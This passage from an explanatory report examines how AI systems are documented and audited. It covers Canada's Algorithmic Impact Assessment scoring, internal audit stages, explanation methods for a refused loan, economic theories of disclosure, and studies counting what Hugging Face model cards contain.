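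Many of the questions can be answered in one word, and a "yes" is easier to justify for some than for others. A vendor that had put one paragraph about sepsis scores in a user manual could claim to have explained the system's decisions. It would need a survey to claim that it surveys its users, and an auditor could ask to see it. On several other questions, a team can answer that it "considered" something, and it may have no record of doing so.

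The list also has a web version. Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI* explains that it produces recommendations and a chart of how well the organisation believes it meets each requirement, and that only the user can see these results. This privacy makes it easier to answer honestly, but it also lets the organisation ignore the recommendations without consequence. The expert group does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the requirements.

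### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make, or help an official make, an administrative decision, such as whether to grant a benefit. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risks, worth up to 169 points. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover measures that reduce those risks, such as consulting the people affected or keeping a record of each decision.

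The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) contains the wording of the questions. Teams state whether the algorithm will be a trade secret and whether it will be "difficult to interpret or to explain". They rate the decision's possible effects on people's rights, health and economic interests from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", and describe how they reached each rating. In the mitigation questions, they also state whether the system can produce reasons for its decisions when required.

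Opacity has little influence on the result. The nine questions about the algorithm are worth at most 15 of the 169 risk points, about 9 percent, while the questions about data and the effects of the decision account for 107. A very opaque model could therefore receive a low score if it handled minor decisions with harmless data. This makes sense for a tool meant to match safeguards to the stakes, but the score is a poor measure of how well anyone understands the model.

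The tool calculates a raw impact score, which is the risk points as a percentage of the maximum. If the mitigation answers earn at least 80 percent of their possible points, the tool deducts 15 percent of the raw score. Otherwise the score does not change. The final percentage places the system in one of four levels.

The table lists some of the duties at each level. The minimum number of expert reviewers comes from a guide to peer review (Government of Canada, 2025). The training and approval duties come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as it stood in April 2024.

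| Level | Final score | Peer review | Staff training | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | None | None | None |
| II: moderate impact | 26–50% | At least one expert | Documentation on the system | None |
| III: high impact | 51–75% | At least one expert | Documentation and training courses | Deputy head, the department's top official |
| IV: very high impact | 76–100% | At least two experts | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify completion | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

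The explanations that the directive requires also vary by level. At the lowest level, a department can publish a general explanation of common results. At higher levels, it must explain the decision to each person who is refused a benefit or service. For the most serious decisions, a human must also make the final choice.

Suppose a department wants to use a model to help assess benefit claims. The department's answers to the risk questions produce a raw score of 54 percent, or about 91 points, which puts the system at level III. If its answers to the mitigation questions earn 62 of the 77 points, or 80.5 percent, the 15 percent deduction applies. The final score is 54 × 0.85 = 45.9 percent, which is level II. The department still needs an expert review, but it no longer needs the deputy head's approval or training courses for its staff.

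With 61 mitigation points, or 79.2 percent, the department would get no deduction and the system would stay at level III. Mitigation questions are worth slightly less than two points each on average, so changing a single answer could move the system down a level. The deduction lowers the level only for raw scores a little above a boundary, roughly 26 to 29 percent, 51 to 58 percent and 76 to 88 percent. The lowest range may matter most for an auditor, because a system with a raw score of 29 percent can fall to 24.65 percent, or level I, where the rules require no peer review.

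### What self-scoring invites

The team that wants the system also supplies the score. It can influence the result without lying, because many questions call for judgement. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a wrongly delayed benefit has a "moderate" or a "high" impact on someone's economic interests. A team that is behind schedule and knows that a higher level means further approvals is likely to choose the lower rating.

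The rule for unknown answers also favours the team on risk questions. The Secretariat instructs teams to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a team gets little or no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it means that an unexamined risk adds as few points as possible. A team that looks into a possible harm and finds it could therefore end up at a higher level than one that never looked. Some questions reduce the problem by offering "unsure" as an answer. A team that is unsure whether its training data are biased, for instance, has to explain why.

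Teams can also earn credit for safeguards they have only promised. They first complete the assessment at the start of the design phase, when many mitigation questions begin with "Will you". They must repeat it before launch, when the questions become "Have you" or "Is there", and publish the final version. An auditor should compare the two versions if both are available, because a safeguard promised in the first and missing from the second may have been dropped to meet a deadline.

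Publication provides some protection where departments comply. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one system run to 20 pages and include the questions, the answers and the resulting duties, so an outsider can challenge a particular answer. Departments should also be ready to supply documents that support their answers. Peer review is a stronger check, but the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires it only from level II upwards, and the team's own answers determine the level. Systems whose teams most underestimated the risks are therefore among the most likely to escape review.

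The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat uses its own judgement to set the points for each question in its tool. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the Secretariat compares each question's importance with that of the others, and has adjusted the scoring as it added questions. An earlier version had only 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, so a score of 54 percent from that version may not mean the same as 54 percent today. Neither score means a 54 percent chance of harm. The World Privacy Forum warns that people who misread such measurements may expect more of a governance tool than it can deliver.

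Even so, self-scoring is a reasonable way to begin, because the team knows the system best and can complete the form before outsiders have anything to test. The score also determines the department's duties, which gives the assessment a force that the European list lacks. But this gives the team a reason to understate the risks, so the score is better evidence of which safeguards the department must adopt than of how risky the system is.

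### The five stages of an internal audit

One remedy is to have other employees check the team's answers. Raji and colleagues propose five stages for this check: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact is any document that the project or the audit produces. The audit takes place during development, so the company can still change or stop the product in response to the findings.

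| Stage | Collected from the product team | Produced during the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Statement of ethical principles; product requirements | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Existing records of the product's development | Map of the people involved; overview of the system; findings from interviews; start of the failure analysis |
| Artifact collection | Model cards, datasheets and design documents | Checklist of required documents |
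| Testing | No new documents required | Results of adversarial tests; chart of ethical risks |
| Reflection | Engineers' contribution to the plan for fixing problems | Final risk analysis; plan for fixing problems; design history file; summary report |

Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with an imaginary consultancy that has two clients. One makes photo booths and wants the camera to take a picture when the customer smiles. The other wants a tool that screens for child abuse. During scoping, the auditors compare each proposal with the consultancy's principles and consider who might be affected. They make very little use of the system itself at this stage. The photo booth seems likely to cause only inconvenience or exclusion. A mistake by the screening tool could contribute to a child's death or the separation of a family.

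In the mapping stage, the auditors interview the product team and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing the ways a design could fail and the consequences. For the screening tool, false positives could overwhelm staff and break up families, while false negatives could leave children in danger. The smile detector might fail people with autism or people from cultures where smiling in photographs is less common. The interviews also help the auditors find out why the team preferred one kind of error to another.

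The auditors then check that they have all the documents they need. The dataset record for the smile detector shows a fairly even gender balance, with 58.1 percent of faces labelled female, but only 22.1 percent of the faces are of people over 46. This gives the auditors a reason to test the detector on older faces. If a document is missing, they may require the team to write it or may write it themselves, but an account written afterwards is weaker evidence of what the team knew when it made a decision.

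Most testing happens in the fourth stage, and the failure analysis determines its priorities. The auditors might give the smile detector images designed to confuse it, or run the screening tool on varied user profiles to see whether it has learned to associate race or poverty with abuse. They then rate each risk as high, medium or low by combining its severity, assessed in the earlier stages, with its likelihood, estimated partly from the tests. The quality of the testing depends on the earlier documents and interviews, because the auditors may never test for a possible failure that nobody has mentioned by this point.

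In the final stage, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a plan with the engineers. The consultancy might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces and leave the automatic camera off until a customer turns it on. It might delay or cancel the screening tool. The auditors also assemble a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, so that someone could later reconstruct the main decisions. But the framework does not set a standard for what counts as good enough, such as how small the gap between two groups' error rates must be. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that AI ethics has no agreed threshold like those in safety engineering.

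The five stages address several weaknesses of self-scoring, because the people who check the answers did not build the product and can compare a model card with the model. But the auditors still work for the company, and Raji and colleagues warn that an audit can become a way to manage the company's reputation. Both of their cases are hypothetical, so the consultancy in the example can cancel the screening tool at no cost, whereas real auditors may have to recommend that their employer give up a paying client. Internal auditors also report mainly to people inside the company, so a customer such as the hospital may never see the findings.

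## What documents can explain, and why they might change conduct

A model also affects people who neither built nor bought it, such as patients and loan applicants. Like the hospital, they have little access to an auditor's findings. They often want to know why the model reached a particular result in their case, which an audit of the development process may not cover. A document's usefulness to them depends on the kind of explanation it contains. For everyone else, its usefulness depends largely on whether having to write or publish it makes the developer behave differently.

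### A refused loan

*Explaining decisions made with AI* is guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI. It is for organisations that use AI to make decisions about people, or to help staff make them. SCL (2020), a society for technology lawyers, noted that it is not a statutory code. The ICO put the guidance under review after a new data law passed in June 2025.

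*What goes into an explanation?*, part of the ICO's guidance, separates process-based from outcome-based explanations. A process-based explanation shows that the organisation followed good practice when it designed and used the system. An outcome-based explanation gives the reasons for one result in everyday language. The ICO lists six subjects for an explanation: the rationale for a decision, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. Most of them have both a process side and an outcome side. For data, the process side includes where the training data came from and how the team checked its quality. The outcome side is the information the system used about the person affected, which might wrongly include someone else's debt.

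According to the ICO, people need the rationale for a decision so they can challenge it or, if they accept it, learn what to change before they apply again. A model card is little help with either.

Suppose a lender refuses a loan to a 23-year-old, who then finds the model card on the lender's website. According to the card, the model turns down 15 percent of applicants under 25 who would have repaid, compared with 8 percent of older ones. (The figures in this example are invented.) That difference might interest a regulator, but the applicant can't tell from the card whether she is one of the 15 percent. The card would have been the same if the lender had approved her. Even the 15 percent is partly guesswork, because a lender only observes repayment on the loans it makes.

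The model might be very simple. It starts at 40 points, adds one for every £1,000 of annual income, subtracts eight for every loan the applicant is still repaying, and approves anyone with at least 45. She earns £24,000 and has three loans, so her score is 40 + 24 − 24 = 40, and the model refused her. An average applicant, with £30,000 and one loan, scores 62. Her two extra loans account for 16 of the 22 points separating her from that applicant, and her lower income accounts for the other six. The lender would approve her if she paid off one loan, which would raise her score to 48, or if she earned £5,000 more, which would raise it to exactly 45.

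This formula does not use age. The error rate is higher for younger applicants for some other reason, perhaps because they tend to earn less. A reader with only the card could easily conclude that the lender had marked her down for being 23.

If the lender published the formula, anyone could do this arithmetic, so a document can contain a full explanation when the model is simple enough. Many models have thousands or billions of interacting numbers, and publishing them would explain nothing to an applicant. For such a model, the lender would need a separate method to explain each case.

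### What people ask about a model

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, collected the questions that such methods might have to answer. They first wrote questions to match existing methods, in nine categories. They then showed this "question bank" to 20 designers and user researchers at IBM and asked what their products' users wanted to know. The interviews produced 170 questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. The three researchers discarded 22 of the rest as too specific to one product and used the other 24 to add five new forms of question.

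The interviews also suggest why people ask for reasons. One designer worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. If the cause is the weather, the user can do nothing about it, but a smaller problem might need only a phone call. The prediction is the same in both cases, so the user needs the reason to choose what to do next.

*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) later matched the categories with techniques and documents. The table applies some of these matches to the loan.

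| The applicant's question | Category | Where an answer could come from |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the model wrong? | Performance | Model card or FactSheet |
| Whose records did the lender train it on? | Data | Datasheet or FactSheet |
| What should the lender use the score for? | Output | Model card or FactSheet |
| Why did it refuse me? | Why | LIME or SHAP |
| What would I have to change? | How to be that | Counterfactual methods |
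| What if I had one loan fewer? | What if | A tool that reruns the model with the change |

LIME creates many slightly altered versions of the application, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original. The formula shows which facts mattered most for applications like this one. SHAP takes the gap between the applicant's score and an average score and divides it among the facts in her application, much as the 22 points were divided above. Counterfactual methods look for a small change that would reverse the decision, such as paying off one loan.

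The same person may need both kinds of explanation. In a 2020 hospital project that the later paper uses as its example, nine doctors and research nurses put 54 questions to a planned system for predicting unplanned admissions. One of them wanted to know why a patient was at risk and what she could change in the patient's care. She also asked which medical conditions the patients in the training data had, to judge when to trust her own experience over the prediction. She could find this in a datasheet, and it would affect how much weight she gave to the system's reasons.

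The original question bank relied on designers to speak for their users. For *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) observed 12 art historians as they searched museum collections with an AI system, and added 11 questions to the existing 49. A frequent one was who had made the system and was responsible for it, which the first section of a model card should answer. The researchers also struggled to tell some of the original questions apart, such as how the system makes predictions and what its overall logic is. An auditor can still use the bank to find gaps in a vendor's document, but two auditors might well classify the same gap differently.

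### Fact sheets for explanation methods

An explanation method can itself be unreliable. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) proposed a document that describes the method instead of the model. It has 36 items under five headings: what the method applies to, how people operate it, how usable its explanations are, what risks it creates and how researchers have tested it.

Several items concern whether an explanation is useful to the person who receives it. For a refused borrower, Sokol and Flach prefer an explanation that mentions the number of active loans to one that mentions age, because borrowers cannot change their age. If paying off any one of three loans would be enough to get approved, they suggest naming the most recent, because people find recent causes more natural.

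Their completed sheet for LIME lists several weaknesses. LIME's explanations are not causal, and each applies only to a single case. They rank the factors behind a decision but don't measure their effects precisely enough to guide what a person does next. The explanation can also change between runs, because LIME draws random samples. Our applicant might learn that her loans counted most against her, but not whether paying one off would be enough. A second run might put her income first.

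Sokol and Flach warn that precise counterfactuals can reveal the exact thresholds in a lender's model, and that someone who collected enough of them might copy the model or learn to cheat it. They suggest vaguer wording, such as "slightly more", which would protect the lender but make the advice harder to follow. They also argue that such a list could have prevented some of LIME's problems had it existed earlier. This is possible, but other researchers had already found LIME's instability by testing it, and a blank item about stability only helps if somebody runs the test.

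A lender's model card could name its explanation method and link to the fact sheet. An auditor could then judge how far to trust the explanations, but the applicant would still need the lender to run the method on her application. Winecoff and Bogen similarly distinguish documents, which can alert people to a possible problem, from explainability methods, which can help them find out what the model did in a particular instance.

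### Four routes to better conduct

A document may improve how people build and use a model even if it doesn't explain any individual decision. Winecoff and Bogen drew on 37 frameworks and 22 empirical studies to identify four ways this could happen.

Most obviously, a document can change conduct by informing the people who adopt the model. A hospital committee might find that a sepsis alert's training data contained no intensive care patients, and decide not to use it there. An engineer might learn before training a model that the dataset's terms rule out the planned use, and so avoid having to discard the model later.

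Documents can also start conversations between teams. Many practitioners only skim a document before asking for a meeting, and designers often prefer to talk to the data scientists directly. A fairly thin document can therefore work well inside one company, where a confused reader can ask a colleague. If the hospital can't reach the vendor's engineers, it needs a more complete document than the vendor's own staff do.

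The third route is ethical reflection, by the writer as well as the reader. An engineer who has to state whether a dataset contains sensitive information must at least think about it, even if nobody opens the document. Software can fill in the size of a dataset or the type of model faster and more accurately than a person, but an engineer who presses a button does not have to think about the answers. Some experts therefore want people to write documents themselves, even where software could do it.

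Documentation may improve development and governance. A team that has to justify its choices may make them more carefully, and a record of failed approaches can keep the next team from repeating them. Auditors can check claims against the record. If the team finds a fault before launch, it can fix the cause, but once the system is live it may have to apply a quick patch or go back to an older version.

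All of this is plausible, but Winecoff and Bogen call the direct evidence for it "limited". Most of the studies they found looked at practitioners at a single point in time, so it is hard to know whether teams worked differently after they started writing documents. Winecoff and Bogen also chose papers for their relevance instead of sampling the literature systematically, and left out work on general fairness checklists. Each route also needs staff with the time to write and the authority to act on what they find.

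### Why silence can look bad

The four routes mostly assume that the company wants to document its model properly. Economists have studied the harder case of a seller who cares only about the price and is willing to hide a bad product. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in a separate paper the same year, found that such a seller may still reveal everything.

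Grossman's example is a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller cannot lie on the label, but can leave it blank or make a vague claim such as "at least six apples". A sensible buyer assumes exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. By the same reasoning, the buyer assumes that a box with no label is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that is consistent with the label, the seller does best by printing the true number.

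The same thing can happen among many firms. Suppose their quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay whatever quality they expect. If every firm is silent, buyers offer the average, 50. Firms above 50 can get more by proving their quality, so they do. The silent firms now average 25, so those above 25 have a reason to prove their quality too. The offer to silent firms falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and keeps falling until only the worst firm has nothing to gain from disclosure. Economists call this unraveling.

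Disclosure usually costs something, however. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, credit the version of the argument with costs to Grossman and Oliver Hart and to Boyan Jovanovic. Suppose that proving quality costs 10. At first only firms above 60 gain by it. Their departure lowers the silent average to 30, so firms above 40 speak, followed by those above 30, 25 and 22.5. The process settles at 20. A firm of quality *x* keeps *x* − 10 if it speaks, and if all the firms below it are silent it receives *x*/2 by joining them. These are equal when

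*x* − 10 = *x*/2, so *x* = 20.

Firms below 20 stay silent. The threshold is twice the cost, so if disclosure cost 50, no firm would gain by speaking.

For an AI company, the cost of disclosure could include running tests, writing up the results, and giving useful information to competitors or to people who might sue. Jovanovic showed that if cost is the only reason firms don't disclose, a law that forces all of them to do so wastes money. This is probably the best economic argument for a deregulatory rule like HTI-5, but it fails if vendors have other reasons not to disclose.

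### Where AI documents break the assumptions

Grossman considers only true claims that anyone can check for free after the sale. A buyer can count apples or weigh a diamond, but to check whether a sepsis alert detects 85 percent of cases, a hospital has to compare months of alerts with patients' diagnoses. Unless auditors or technical methods of verification can expose false claims, a vendor with a poor model can publish the same figure as a vendor with a good one, so buyers have no reason to treat silence as worse than a claim.

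The argument also assumes that sellers know how good their products are. Many vendors may never have tested their models on, say, patients over 85, and the hospital can't tell which ones have. A vendor with a bad result can therefore withhold it and pass for one that never ran the test.

Dranove and Jin note that unraveling can also fail if buyers ignore the information, don't understand it or draw naive conclusions from its absence. The table shows the effect of each problem in the example above. Each row changes only one thing, and the last two assume that disclosure is free.

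| Change to the example | Firms that know their quality but stay silent |
|---|---|
| None | Only the very worst |
| Disclosure costs 10 | Below 20 |
| Half of buyers assume that a silent firm is average | Below about 33 |
| Half of firms have never measured their quality | Below about 41 |

In the third row, the price is the average of what the two groups of buyers would offer. In the last row, the silent firms include both untested firms, whose average quality is 50, and tested firms, whose average is about 21. Their combined average is about 41, so a firm that knows its quality is lower than that prefers to stay silent and be taken for an untested one. More bad models could therefore go undisclosed when some vendors haven't tested theirs than when disclosure has a fairly large cost.

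Another assumption is that quality lies on a single scale. A model has several kinds of error rate, each of which can differ between groups, and a vendor can publish only the most favourable. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman who shows a chart on which one furnace has a lower lifetime cost. Even if the chart is accurate, the buyer should still wonder which charts the salesman chose not to show. A standard form makes such omissions easier to notice, because a reader who knows that every card has a space for results by age can see when it is empty.

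Competition does not always encourage disclosure. Dranove and Jin cite a model in which two rival firms both stay silent because disclosure would push them into a price war. They use a similar argument to explain why cigarette makers, even those with less harmful cigarettes, avoided discussing long-term harm. The information would have reduced demand for all cigarettes. An AI company might likewise be reluctant to publish a weakness that customers would assume its competitors share.

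If vendors still don't disclose results, a government can require them to, but the effect depends on how the rule is worded. A drug company that must publish every finding about side effects might run fewer studies of them. Similarly, a rule that vendors must publish any results they have for older patients gives them a reason not to test their models on those patients, much as the Canadian rule that gives unknown risks the lowest score discourages looking for risks. Requiring the test itself avoids this problem but may create another, since firms can improve whatever they must report and neglect the rest. Some evidence suggests that publishing death rates led American hospitals and surgeons to avoid the sickest patients.

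Economists developed these arguments for ordinary goods and services, so applying them to AI documents is an inference. The arguments are more useful for predicting which facts a vendor will leave out than how many.

### The objection that documents mislead

Some critics doubt that more complete documents would help much. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued that seeing inside a system is different from understanding it, and that transparency achieves little if nobody has the power to act on what they see. A patient may read that the sepsis alert is less accurate for people his age, but he can't switch it off or choose a hospital with a better one while he is seriously ill.

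A document may also do harm by making people feel safer than they are, even if it contains no false statements. Winecoff and Bogen report that some practitioners hesitated to list ethical concerns because they feared readers would take the list as a sign that everything was under control. Sokol and Flach cite psychological research in which merely giving people an explanation made them more likely to believe it. Dranove and Jin describe the most worrying evidence, from research on advisers with a conflict of interest. When the advisers disclosed the conflict, listeners did not discount the advice enough, and the advisers could feel entitled to exaggerate more.

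The vendor of the sepsis alert could behave similarly. After warning in its model card that the alert often misses sepsis in patients over 85, it might consider its duty done and never fix the fault. The committee might read the warning, feel reassured by the vendor's honesty and approve the alert for every ward. If the committee would otherwise have tested the alert on its own patients, the card has made those patients less safe. The research on advisers did not study buyers of machine learning models, so the size of this effect is unknown, but the objection is serious because a better-written card could make the effect worse.

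### Writing for a reader and a decision

The usual reply is that a document should have a named audience and help it make a particular decision. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue this in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, drawing on their experience of corporate reporting on climate and human rights. They borrow the accounting term "material" for information whose absence could change a reader's decision. A benchmark score may be material to a customer but matter little to an investor. The principle is sound, although neither author is neutral. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has published its own recommendations on disclosure and is a client of Allison-Hope.

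Winecoff and Bogen add that readers can act only within their roles. A compliance officer can't rewrite the code, and a data scientist can't carry out a legal review. Readers also look for different things. When one group of researchers designed a document for healthcare data, machine learning experts cared most about what the dataset contained, while healthcare experts wanted to know how clinicians had made the diagnoses. Separate documents would serve both kinds of expert better, but they would take more writing and increase the risk that one version goes out of date.

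The committee has to decide which wards, if any, should use the sepsis alert. It needs the expected number of false alarms per day, the share of cases missed in each age group, and a recommendation on what to test locally before launch. A nurse has to decide what to do when the alarm sounds, and could use a card of a few lines. The refused borrower needs the main reasons for the decision, a change that would reverse it, and the name of someone who can review it. None of these readers would get much from a general-purpose card, and the borrower's document has to be different for every applicant.

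Writing a document for a specific reader deals well with the complaint that people see without understanding. It also reduces false assurance, because a warning such as "do not use on the geriatric ward without a local test" is less likely to reassure readers than a paragraph on limitations. But it gives the patient no more power and does not correct false figures. It does make a document's value easier to measure, since researchers can give the document to some of its intended readers, withhold it from others and compare their decisions.

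## Counting what published documents contain

Economic theory predicts that developers will leave out some information, such as poor results, and content analysis can help test whether they do. Researchers can count how many documents cover each subject without the developers' cooperation, so they can study thousands of models at once. But the totals depend heavily on the counting rules.

### How researchers code a document

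To code a document, a researcher answers a fixed list of questions about it. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, turned the nine sections of the original model card proposal into 22 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a document explains when to use the model. They applied the questions to 132 documents. Fifty were cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, 28 came from companies, and 24 were model cards on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The remaining 30, included for comparison, were GitHub models' introductory files that did not mention model cards.

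The researchers first tried to judge how well each document covered a subject, but the raters disagreed too often. Even the yes-or-no questions took three rounds of testing, in which several people coded the same documents, compared their answers and rewrote whatever was unclear. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

Suppose two raters each find a list of unsuitable uses in 30 of 100 cards, and give the same answer on 82 of the cards. If both had said yes at random 30 percent of the time, they would have agreed on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58 percent. Kappa is the share of the remaining 42 percentage points that they achieved:

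κ = (0.82 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.57

Bhat and colleagues reached an agreement score of 0.59 in the second round of coding, then 0.73 on the three most disputed questions after rewriting those questions. One of the researchers coded the full set of 132 documents alone, so a difference of a few percentage points between two of their results could come from that person's judgement.

A yes means only that the document has something on the subject. One question was whether a document describes the inputs that the model can handle. A Hugging Face card described its model as a language model trained on Dutch, but did not specify whether it suited news, social media or speech. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which finds people in images, gave the exact image size and listed problems with poor light, objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels and objects more than 20 percent hidden. Both descriptions could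 be counted as a yes. A sepsis vendor's claim to detect 85 percent of cases could also be counted as a yes, even if the true figure were 60 percent.

A "no" can also be misleading, because the raters did not follow links unless the document made clear what they led to. Of the 132 documents, 45 linked to an academic paper without summarising it. Bhat and colleagues reasonably argue that users should not have to search a research paper for basic facts. But an auditor should treat a "no" as a reason to look elsewhere or ask the developer, because the test may have been done.

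### The first counts, from 2022

Only four of the 22 items appeared in more than half of the documents: the type of model, its date or version, its intended uses and its expected inputs. Unsuitable uses were listed in 32 percent, and 35 percent included some discussion of bias or ethics. Fewer than 10 percent described how the developer had dealt with an ethical problem, and fewer than 10 percent gave any measurements to support their statements about ethics.

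Hugging Face displays every model's introductory file as a "model card", whatever it contains. On average, these cards covered about as much as the GitHub files that never mentioned model cards. Developers on GitHub who had chosen the format themselves covered more, as did companies. Those developers may already have cared more about documentation, so the difference does not show that the format improved their work.

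Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, studied Hugging Face on a much larger scale. In October 2022 the site had 74,970 models. Only 32,111 of them had a card, but those models received 90.5 percent of all downloads. There were too many cards to read, so the researchers used software that searched for words associated with each section.

| Section | Share of all cards | Share of cards for the 100 most downloaded models |
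|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers described how they made a model much more often than how well it worked. Many sections also contained little information. The software found results, such as accuracy scores, in only about 27 percent of the evaluation sections. These were usually averages over a whole test set, so separate results for different groups, the main purpose of the original proposal, were very rare.

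Two tools that wrote text automatically while building the model produced about 85 percent of the environmental sections. These sections gave readers an estimate of carbon emissions, but they are poor evidence that the developers had thought about the subject. The number of models was doubling every 22 weeks, and the share of cards with sections on limitations and evaluation was falling. Both studies describe cards written before ChatGPT, so they are more useful as a historical baseline than as a guide to current practice.

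### Popular open models in 2026

A more recent count, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), covers the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. These are open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download and run. Of the 500, 99.6 percent had a card and 85 percent had an explicit licence. Some safety content appeared in 75.2 percent. Only 21.2 percent had an acceptable use policy, which lists what people may not do with the model.

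Popular models now normally have a card, but the safety figure is probably too high. Chae and colleagues searched for keywords based on a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and some of the words are very common. Any word beginning "capabilit" counts towards chemical, biological and nuclear risks, "environment" counts towards environmental harm, and words beginning "interact" count towards problems between people and AI. The sentence "Create a virtual environment and run the interactive demo to see the model's capabilities" could therefore count towards all three categories. A statement that the model "makes things up" would count towards none, because the list has "hallucinate" and "fabricate" instead.

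The figure for use policies, 21.2 percent, also depends on a coding rule. It covers only models whose cards or licences refer to a policy, not all models whose developers have one. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the researchers did not count it because neither the models' cards nor their licences mention it. Qwen models make up 19.2 percent of the sample, so including them would have raised the total to 40.4 percent. The rule is sensible for a study of documentation, since a policy can't guide people who don't know it exists.

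Chae and colleagues also read the safety content more closely and found many general warnings, such as that a model may produce harmful text, with no description of the tests or failures behind them. Developers rarely explained how other companies' models had influenced their own, for example by generating training examples. A hospital that adapts an open model could therefore inherit weaknesses from another model it has never heard of.

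### Subjects that the form leaves out

Counting what cards contain reveals little about what they should contain. For *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) collected 43 ethical requirements, mostly from 26 sets of AI guidelines, including the EU's assessment list, and then looked for each requirement in ten model cards. Five of the cards had been praised in earlier studies, and the other five described models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025.

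The five praised cards together met 13 of the 43 requirements, and the five trending ones met 11. All ten had information about the quality of training or testing. None covered explainability or user autonomy, which includes whether a person can override the model. Several mentioned possible bias, but none described how the developer had looked for it.

Some of these gaps come from the form itself. Puhlfürß and colleagues found no requirement about explainability in the original model card proposal, where interpretability is only an optional addition. They also did not find user autonomy in the proposal, in FactSheets or in the fact sheets for explanation methods. A developer could complete every section of a model card and still omit both subjects. Fairness is different because results by group are part of the form, so a card without them is incomplete.

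Ten cards are too few to show how common each gap is. Even if a quarter of all cards covered explainability, about 6 percent of random samples of ten would include none that did. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found some mention of interpretability in about 20 percent, which is compatible with finding none in a sample of ten.

### Why the percentages do not match

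Liang and colleagues found a limitations section in 17.4 percent of cards in 2022, and Chae and colleagues found safety content in 75.2 percent in 2026. The earlier figure includes thousands of models that hardly anyone used, whereas the later one covers only the most popular, so the difference doesn't show that developers became four times as careful. Among the top 100 models in 2022, 39 percent had a limitations section.

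The studies also counted different things. The table shows how each study would probably treat the sentence "The model may reflect bias in its training data" if it appeared in a card under the heading "Notes".

| Study | What the researchers looked for | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Words that identify a standard section | May miss it because of the heading |
| Chae and colleagues | A listed keyword anywhere in the card | Counts it as safety content |
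| Bhat and colleagues | An answer to a specific question | Yes for discussing ethics; no for measurements |
| Puhlfürß and colleagues | A specific ethical requirement | No, because it names no method for detecting bias |
| Mamirov and colleagues | Detailed, brief or no coverage | Brief mention |

Inconsistent headings make section counts especially unreliable. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the 100 cards and the documents for five leading models. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, and even licence information appeared under eight. Counting keywords avoids this problem, but a serious warning and a passing remark then count the same. To measure a change over time, researchers would have to apply the same rules to similar samples from both years.

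### Do popular models have better cards?

Liang and colleagues found that cards averaged 521 words for the 100 most downloaded models, 384 for the top 1,000 and 191 for all cards. But Bhat and colleagues found no significant difference between models in Hugging Face's top 100 and those ranked from 101 to 370. Among the 500 models Chae and colleagues studied, downloads explained less than 1 percent of the variation in safety and governance keywords.

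Most of the disagreement comes from the range of models each study compared. Liang and colleagues compared famous models with a population that included many student projects and abandoned experiments. The other researchers compared very popular models with slightly less popular ones. Similarly, height could help predict who plays professional basketball but not who scores most on a professional team.

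The comparison by Bhat and colleagues was also small, with 20 cards in one group and 30 in the other. Liang and colleagues found a limitations section for roughly 39 percent of the top 100 models and 22 percent of the top 1,000. If those were the true rates for the more popular models and the others in Bhat and colleagues' comparison, a sample of this size would detect the difference only about one time in four.

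That does not explain the result from Chae and colleagues, who studied ten times as many models. They found the developer's identity mattered much more than popularity. Meta and Google used many safety keywords and Alibaba used few, and cards from the same developer tended to resemble one another. If a company uses one template for all its models, its most and least popular models will have similar cards. Keywords and length are also different measures, and practices may have changed since 2022.

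A buyer can expect more from a well-known model's card than from an obscure one's, but download figures aren't a good basis for choosing between two well-known models. Popularity and fuller cards may be linked because popular developers have more time to write, or because fuller cards attract users. Liang and colleagues tested the second explanation in a separate experiment.

### A transparency score for leading developers

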